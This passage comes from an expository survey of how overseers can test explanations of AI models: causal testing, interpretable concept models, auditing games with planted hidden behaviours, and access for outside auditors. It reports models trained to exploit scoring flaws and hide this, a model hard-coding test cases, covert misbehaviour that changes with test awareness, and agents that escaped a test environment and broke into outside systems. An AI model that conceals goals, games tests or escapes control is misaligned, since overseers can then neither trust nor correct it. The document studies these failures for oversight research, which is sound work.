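| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | 50.0% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | about 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | 50.0% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

The method needs examples of the unusual cases in advance, because it learned which changes are natural from unlabelled images in which the tiles disagreed. It also doesn't show which of the models is right, and the scores above assume that someone picks the best model for each test.

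However, picking one may take fairly little data. When Teney and colleagues applied the method to images of possible tumours, they set aside 1% of the images from a new hospital, fewer than 1,000. A model's accuracy on these images predicted its accuracy on the rest almost perfectly.

An auditor with a single trained network can use the rival models to design tests. Suppose the network relies on one tile and the auditor doesn't know which. If the auditor shows it an image whose digit and house number indicate one label while its clothing and vehicle indicate the other, the network's prediction will rule out two of the four tiles. Its prediction on a second image that pairs the tiles differently will identify which of the remaining two it uses.

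*Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) later applied the idea to METABRIC, a collection of breast cancer records, and found three accurate models that shared no important genes with the models from ten ordinary training runs. The models may still have captured the same biology, since genes often vary together. The paper also suggests measuring how much freedom a dataset leaves by repeatedly adding a model that must differ from all the earlier ones and seeing how quickly performance falls. Nobody has yet shown that this measure works. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) instead combines equally good models that have different explanations, to cope with data unlike the training data. That may improve predictions, but it doesn't help an auditor determine which explanation fits a particular network.

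### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels: association (what we can predict from what we observe), intervention (what would happen if we changed something), and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different).

One question about association in the corner-kick prompt is whether the model answers "plausible" more often when users favor that answer, which it might do only because users are usually right. Deleting the user's opinion and running the model again answers a question about intervention. The counterfactual question is whether this particular answer would have changed if the user had given no opinion and everything else had stayed the same, including the random numbers used to sample the answer. Many counterfactual checks use new random numbers for the second run,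 so they are interventions in Pearl's terms.

Answers at one level generally don't determine the answers at the next. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much information is missing. One of its constructions works like an electrical circuit with a main switch, ten relays and ten lamps. The main switch is on half the time, and the relays turn on and off with it. A lamp lights when the main switch and all the relays connected to that lamp are on.

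Someone who only watches will see everything turn on and off together. Each of the 100 possible connections between the ten relays and ten lamps could be present or absent, so there are 2^100 possible circuits, and watching for longer can't eliminate any of them. But if the observer forces one relay off, the lamps connected to it stay dark while the others still light half the time. This shows which of that relay's ten possible connections exist, so ten experiments reveal the whole circuit.

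Emadi proves a general limit on such experiments. Let N be the number of models that give the same answers at the lower level, and R the largest number of different results that any one experiment could have. A strategy that is guaranteed to find the right answer in t experiments must satisfy

R^t ≥ N

With N = 2^100 and R = 2^10, t is at least 10. If the observer could see only one lamp in each experiment, R would be 2 and t would be at least 100 experiments. The value of an intervention therefore depends on how much of the result the tester can read. The limit also assumes that each experiment reveals exact probabilities, which in practice could take many runs.

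Some models differ in ways that no intervention of this kind can reveal. Suppose a model answers by tossing a fair coin. In one version, heads always means "plausible". In the other, heads means "plausible" if the user gave no opinion and "implausible" if they did. Both versions answer "plausible" half the time whether or not the user gave an opinion, so every experiment has the same chance of each result under either version. R is then 1, and running more experiments can't tell the two versions apart.

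But if the tester replays the same toss with and without the opinion, the answer changes only in the second version. A tester can run this test on a language model by fixing the random numbers it uses for sampling, but not if each answer is freshly sampled.

Emadi also shows that observation alone determines the result of every intervention if we know which variables directly affect which, their sources of randomness are independent, and every combination of values sometimes occurs. Someone with full access to a neural network knows how its units are connected, but the last condition can easily fail. In the network with two redundant pathways, for example, A and B were always equal until a researcher intervened to make them differ.

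Emadi designed these systems to be as ambiguous as possible, so they show how large the gap can be but not its actual size in a trained language model.

### What it takes to separate two hypotheses

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) combined well-chosen tests with deeper interventions in small image networks. Each image shows three handwritten digits. The first is a pointer that selects the left of the other two digits if it is below 5 and the right one otherwise. The network has to classify the selected digit as either below 5 or 5 and above.

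In the simplest version, large digits are always red and small ones always green. For each digit, a network might use the shape, use the colour, require both to indicate a large digit, or accept either. Four possibilities for each of three digits give 64 candidate explanations. Networks trained only on such images were 100% accurate on them, but they had learned to use the colour. The intended explanation, that they use the shape, gave the wrong prediction for 52% of the interventions that changed one or two things.

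Khanzadeh and colleagues define the separation cost of two hypotheses as the lowest cost of any intervention on which their predictions differ. Here the cost is the number of things changed, such as a digit's colour or size. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the network reads the pointer's shape or its colour. If one of the other two digits is large and one is small, recolouring the pointer is enough, so the separation cost is 1. If both are large, it makes no difference which one the pointer selects, so the tester must also change something else. In the four-cue example, "A" and "A, and B or C" have a separation cost of 2, which is why removing one cue at a time couldn't distinguish them.

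One method repeatedly runs the least resource-intensive intervention on which any remaining candidate explanations disagree, then discards those whose predictions were wrong. It stops when the remaining candidates agree about every intervention within a chosen resource limit. If the original list included the true explanation, the remaining candidates' predictions are then guaranteed to be right for all those interventions, even the ones nobody ran.

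With image edits of up to two changes, six tests were always enough, the fewest any method could guarantee for 64 candidate explanations. The tests made 8.6 changes in total on average, compared with 25.9 when the tester chose tests at random. Even a tester who knew the right explanation and only had to rule out the others would have needed 7.0. But planning the tests can take a lot of computation, because finding the smallest intervention that separates the candidates is hard in general.

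The researchers then compared image edits, which they call visual interventions, with white-box interventions, which can also change the network's internal units.

| Up to two changes per test | Visual | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| Number of possible tests | 21 | 102 |
| Average changes needed, with chosen tests | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| Average changes needed, with random tests | 25.9 | 95.3 |
| Conclusions that were correct, ordinary networks | 100% | 99% |
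| Conclusions that were correct, bypass networks | 100% | 0% |

For ordinary networks, internal access did not help, because image edits could already separate the candidates. It made random testing much slower by adding many tests on which the candidates agreed.

The bypass networks were deliberately built with a misleading internal unit. The unit encoded the pointer's size, but the network did not use it and read the pointer through another route. With image edits, the method correctly concluded that the network's answers depended on the pointer's colour. White-box conclusions also had to include a prediction of what would happen if someone flipped the internal unit. In all 64 candidates, the prediction was that this would redirect the pointer, but it did nothing, so all 64 were wrong.

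The method didn't detect this because it only checks where candidates disagree, and they all agreed about that unit. When it flipped the unit to test another digit, it counted the unchanged answer as evidence about that digit. All its white-box conclusions about these networks were wrong.

Tests chosen because the surviving explanations disagree on them may therefore miss a mistake that all the explanations share. Running some random tests as well can expose such mistakes. Twenty random interventions exposed 93% of the wrong conclusions. By the rule of three, if the survivors' shared predictions are wrong for 10% of interventions, about 30 random tests give a 95% chance of catching an error.

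Internal access made it possible to find the bypass, which image edits couldn't reveal. But the researchers had built these networks with a single unit for each digit. In a language model, a tester would first have to find where the relevant information is stored, and that step can introduce more ambiguity.

### Ruling explanations out in advance

A preference for simple explanations removes more candidates than any of these tests. In the four-cue example, 2,048 rules fit the five results, but only four of them depend on at most two cues, and only one depends on a single cue. A tester who insists on a single cue can therefore rule out all but one without running the model again, while another yes/no test would have halved the set.

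There is some evidence that training favours simple rules. Teney and colleagues' ordinary models relied on a few pixels of the handwritten digit, the easiest tile to learn, and ignored the other three tiles. But what is simple for a network may not seem simple to a person. Someone who saw Khanzadeh and colleagues' task might assume that a network trained on it reads the digits, when it reads their colour. And in the network with two pathways, a preference for small circuits ruled out the only correct circuit. It therefore makes sense to test simpler explanations first, but not to stop testing because an explanation is simple.

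Allowing only linear maps between an explanation and a network's activations carries a similar risk, because the network may store some information nonlinearly.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by building the restriction into the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, Guide Labs's language model that computes its outputs through a fixed library of more than 33,000 named concepts. To build the library, the researchers had a language model tag passages from 6.6 million documents, then grouped about 500 million tags into concepts ranging from broad subjects to details of tone.

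A standard language model computes a list of numbers, h, and uses it to score every possible next word. Steerling-8B splits this list into three parts just before the scoring step:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the contribution of the named concepts, u is the contribution of unnamed concepts that the model learned for itself, and ε is the remainder. Because the scoring step is linear, each word's score splits into the same three parts. Suppose the word "goal" has a score of 10, of which 5 comes from named concepts, 4 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder. If the named concept "football" contributed 3 of the 5 points, deleting its contribution at this step lowers the score by exactly 3.

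### Discovery or stipulation?

For this last step, the explanation is true by design. The split is always exact because ε is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. The explanation's usefulness depends on how small ε is and whether the concepts match their labels.

In Steerling-8B, the two kinds of concept together account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a word's score. Because this figure includes concepts without names, a model could score highly on this measure while relying heavily on concepts that nobody can interpret.

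The labels can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The calculated contribution of the concept to an output would be correct, but a reader would misunderstand why the concept contributed. A language model rated how well each concept's label matched the words the concept promotes, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5.

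Most of the model's computation happens before the split, in an ordinary network that the restriction doesn't explain. The part that handles concepts has only about 4% of the parameters. Suppose the model answers the corner-kick question with "plausible" and the largest contribution comes from a concept labelled "agreement". An auditor would know the last step, but not whether the user's opinion, the worked examples or a hidden tag had activated the concept. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

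To find out what activated the concept, the auditor would have to go back to editing the prompt. Steerling-8B is better suited to this than many other language models because it was trained to fill in masked words, so a prompt with the user's opinion masked resembles its training data. Many other models are rarely or never trained on masked text, so their answers may change only because the edited prompt is unfamiliar.

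Madsen and colleagues also present the fixed library as a response to the Rashomon effect, since the explanations for every model trained this way use the same terms. This makes different models' explanations easier to compare, but it doesn't guarantee that they match, because models from two training runs could still produce the same answer from different concepts.

The concepts appear to reduce performance only modestly. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the models also differ in their data and design. The researchers tested the effect more directly by training smaller models with and without the concepts, across a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the concepts made performance slightly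 worse, by an amount that didn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B itself did slightly worse than they had predicted from the smaller models, with a loss of 2.72 instead of 2.61.

The restriction is also hard to apply in practice. The researchers had to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with concepts, and they applied the restriction from the start of training. They expect weaker guarantees if a developer adds it to an existing model by further training. An outside auditor who can't retrain the model can't add it.

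## How few explanations an overseer needs

An overseer can sometimes act while several explanations survive. If they all lead to the same answer to the question at hand, the overseer doesn't need to know which one is right.

### Ten explanations of a loan model

Suppose a bank wants to use a model to approve loans. A regulator will block the model if an applicant's postcode can affect the decision, because postcodes can stand in for race. After several hundred tests, ten explanations of the model's reasoning still fit the results. In some of them, the model compares income with debt and then looks for missed payments. In others, it looks for missed payments first or combines everything into one score. None of the ten gives the postcode any role, so under all of them, removing it would never change a decision. The regulator can approve the model without knowing which explanation is correct.

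Now suppose that in one of the ten explanations, the model uses the postcode when an applicant has no credit history, and that every applicant in the tests had a credit history. The regulator then has to reconsider whether to block the model. Testers should remove the postcodes of applicants without a credit history, since the explanations differ on those cases. If no decisions change, the postcode explanation is wrong and the other nine agree. If some do change, the other nine are wrong and the regulator should block the model.

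Even when all ten agree about the postcode, they may be too many for a different question.

| Question | Answer under the ten explanations | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Can the postcode change a decision? | No under all ten | Yes |
| Would a refused applicant get the loan if she paid off her credit card? | Yes under six, no under four | No |
| Which part of the network should engineers alter to make it ignore old missed payments? | Ten different parts | No |

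Even two remaining explanations can be too many to answer the last question. In the network with two redundant pathways, for example, the two explanations implied disabling different units.

Model class reliance tests for similar agreement among models that predict well, and Mahale's filability criterion tests for it among analysts' descriptions of a circuit.

Agreement means little if the list omits the right explanation, as with Khanzadeh and colleagues' bypass networks, so the regulator should also run some random tests.

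How much disagreement an overseer can tolerate depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that the dissenting explanation is right, L the loss from approving a model that uses postcodes, and D the loss from blocking one that doesn't. Approval has the lower expected loss if

pL < (1 − p)D, which is the same as p < D / (D + L)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the regulator can approve the model when p is below 50%. If wrongly approving it is 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking it, p has to be below 1%. In that case, with p at 5%, the regulator should block the model, at an expected loss of 0.95D, unless a test that would settle the matter costs less. The value of p is a judgement, so it isn't automatically 10% when one explanation in ten conflicts with the others.

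Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that explanations should meet a higher standard when acting on a wrong one would do more harm. They think that knowing how often the descriptions are wrong may be enough for exploratory work, but that an audit should rely only on descriptions that have passed an intervention test.

### Games with a planted answer

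Researchers use auditing games to test whether access to a model's internals helps people find the right explanation. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then see whether auditors who don't know what the behaviour is can find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a well-known game in which four teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send prompts failed. This doesn't show that looking inside the model made the difference, because the training data may have helped more.

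Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

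An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and finished with ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. A successful run could therefore leave an overseer with nine wrong explanations to eliminate, although Sheshadri and colleagues consider checking a hypothesis much easier than thinking of one.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
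|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatic continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words a helper model supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's activations. Steering models towards honesty did harm partly because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

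The five tools that used activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the investigator did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than with ordinary chat.

Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and with ordinary chat the investigator noticed this in only 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that a person can often recognise, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

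Finding a clue was often not enough. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and never identified the cheating.

The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily tools can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to favour Italian food or to bring up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but tools that examine a model's internals still detected the quirk far more easily in some models than in others. The quirk was often harder to find when the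 researchers had mixed the relevant examples into the model's original training data, which is closer to how an accidental flaw might arise. It was usually harder still when a model had learned the quirk by imitating another model.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar problem in models with planted biases about race or gender. How much the tools revealed varied with the models' performance on other measures. A high success rate in an auditing game may therefore reflect a convenient way of planting the behaviour.

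### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* tested internal tools on odd behaviour that arose without anyone intending it. Its automated pipeline, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. A model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
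3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so inputs of 10 and 2 produce values from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, apparently because it took "max" to be the highest possible result. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

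The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out anything in between. This gap makes it unlikely that chance decided a label. The labels don't depend on whether the investigator's explanation was right, because they are based only on the measured change.

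Another model, the predictor, then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. The researchers compared its predictions with and without three tools that read activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in English. The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

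| What the predictor saw | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With the activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With the natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With the sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting each tool's prompts and settings and found no improvement.

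The tools usually detected both the feature the edit targeted and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour in only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues were common, but the predictor could already get most of the information in them from the conversation.

The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes misled the predictor. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

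### Training models to predict themselves

The researchers also used these experiments to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. After training, both models predicted more accurately on new conversations, including some from a different source, and came close to Opus 4.8's accuracy.

The training didn't include questions about hints, but its effect carried over to them. When a user had given an opinion about who was at fault in a story, the untrained Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in only 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model predicted a change far too rarely, and even after training it did so in just 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

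This doesn't seem to come from models having special knowledge of themselves. Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well from the same data, and vice versa. Mayne and colleagues had found a small advantage for models' own explanations, but on different tasks and without this training.

Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, which misled strong observers. To learn whether one edit matters, an overseer may do better asking a trained model for a yes or no than for its reasons.

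### Why internal tools help in one case and not the other

A planted behaviour often leaves traces that seem out of place. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, the word may show up in its activations when nothing in the prompt mentions it, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. But the cause of the randomNum mistake was already in the prompt, so an auditor would learn nothing new from finding "max" in Gemma's activations. The auditor would have to show that this name, and not some other part of the prompt, caused the error.

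The tasks also differ in that an auditor in a game has to discover a behaviour, whereas CHIVE's predictor already knows the behaviour and has to judge a proposed cause. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that proposing causes is often the easy part. The researchers described four odd behaviours whose causes had come from a natural-language autoencoder and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes. In every case, the right cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

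CHIVE gave its predictors only read access, because letting them change the prompt or the activations would come close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to forecast. Its result therefore isn't evidence against methods that change activations, such as the Dallas swap.

But the type of access probably matters less than the type of behaviour. In *AuditBench*, the two best internal tools were the activation oracle, which only reads activations, and a form of steering, which changes them. Each did better than ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

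Internal tools add little on questions that an overseer can settle by editing a prompt, since a full CHIVE investigation costs only a dollar or two in model fees. They matter more when no clean edit exists, for example when an overseer wants to know whether unspoken awareness of a test changed a model's behaviour. Nobody can score the tools directly on such questions. Their failure on easier questions is a reason to trust them less on these harder ones, but it doesn't prove that they fail on them.

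### An explanation that only points

Šekrst and Geld argue that one of these tools, the natural-language autoencoder, has a design flaw. The autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a few phrases of English, and the other reconstructs the activation from those phrases. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In three Claude models, the reconstructions captured roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

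A description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. Suppose the tool reports that an activation occurs around words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the part about "sorry" is enough to rebuild the activation, the part about softening bad news could be true, false or missing without lowering the score. The test therefore can't rule out any description that identifies the same activation, even one that is wrong about its purpose.

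There is some evidence for this from an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers removed individual claims from the descriptions. Removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim related to the text also did more damage than removing an unrelated false claim, so the score partly depends on how close a claim is to the subject. The rate of invented details didn't fall during training. All the removed claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about the model's reasoning.

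The tool has also had successes. When Claude was about to end a line of poetry with "rabbit", the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and used the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. An AI investigator using a natural-language autoencoder found the root cause of the hidden behaviour in Marks and colleagues' model without seeing the training data, which investigators with earlier tools hadn't managed.

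Šekrst and Geld accept that an edited word can point to an activation that affects the output, but they object to treating the rest of the description as established. For example, steering and more realistic prompts can show that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but that state might track artificial wording rather than a belief about being tested. They recommend reporting what an activation is about separately from what it supposedly does, and calling the latter a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it.

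Anthropic's researchers advise users to treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other methods. But Šekrst and Geld point out that those checks are hardest to find for hidden goals and deception, where people most want to use the tool.

### What evidence can justify action

Overseers may also have to convince other people. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argued that internal evidence alone is unlikely to persuade a company to withdraw a valuable model. Suppose a detector for deception activates whenever a model discusses its safety research, but nobody can point to anything harmful the model has done. Greenblatt expects decision-makers to want to see behaviour they can understand, even if the detector has strong scientific support.

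Behaviour is so persuasive partly because the explanations that haven't been ruled out support the same response. Mythos 5 may have attacked a real software project because it thought the target was simulated or because it didn't care, but either explanation supports keeping such a model off the open internet. Some explanations of a detector's signal are innocent, such as a reaction to the topic of deception, and these don't support the same response as the others.

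Greenblatt still sees uses for internal methods. They could help researchers find a prompt on which the model does something clearly dangerous, or interpret bad behaviour that has already been found. A company's own staff could also take more precautions based on evidence that wouldn't convince outsiders.

Some readers of *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* thought it underrated these methods. One argued that if a detector works, further research should be able to turn its warning into a behavioural demonstration or show that it was a false alarm. Another compared detectors to recordings of the brain's electrical activity, which doctors sometimes act on before a patient has symptoms because similar patterns have predicted illness in the past. Greenblatt agreed that a track record would help, but doubted it would help much unless the detector had been right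 many times about models in real use.

Greenblatt's claim is mainly a forecast of how people will react, and one reader complained that the post offered little evidence for it. The claim also doesn't settle what an overseer should believe. Internal evidence that fails to convince a board of directors can still be a good reason to run more tests.

Current internal methods are unlikely to rule out deception with high confidence. They miss some features and misread others, and researchers who find no deceptive reasoning may have looked in the wrong place. These methods can still help if they catch cases that behavioural tests miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and an internal detector misses 50%. If the misses are independent, only 10% of deceptive models pass both. If the detector catches only models that the behavioural tests already catch, 20% still pass both.

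### What outside auditors can get

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) supports its call for deeper access with an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed the model's written thoughts about being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers had to edit o3's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow, but they didn't need to see its activations.

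Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get the model's full chain of thought and activations, versions of it with fewer safeguards, and permission to retrain it. If a developer suppresses test awareness in its own evaluations, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, adequate access for a developer's own evaluators already includes the chain of thought and, where appropriate, activations.

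The access an auditor needs depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit and varied the auditor's access, the number of queries, and the size of the network that analysed the results. One audit estimated how differently small models treated two groups of people, and more queries and a larger network helped it more than deeper access did. Another checked whether a developer had passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another, and access was decisive for this. The third tried to detect lies by four language models. Most of the benefit of access came from seeing a single hidden layer, and seeing more layers didn't always help with new kinds of lie. A regulator with a question like the one about postcodes might therefore gain more from extra queries than from seeing the model's activations.

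In practice, developers decide what outsiders can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access to model internals, source code and training data as "currently highly limited". Some outsiders get more than the usual black-box access. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* reports that several outside organisations could read its models' chains of thought directly, and that some organisations tested models with and without safeguards.

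Developers worry about exposing trade secrets. As a compromise, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes that evaluators work inside protected hardware. They would receive signals from the model's internal computations but never its raw parameters, and a controlled channel would limit what they could take away.

Outside investigators can have limited access even after a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't run even a simple counterfactual check on it.
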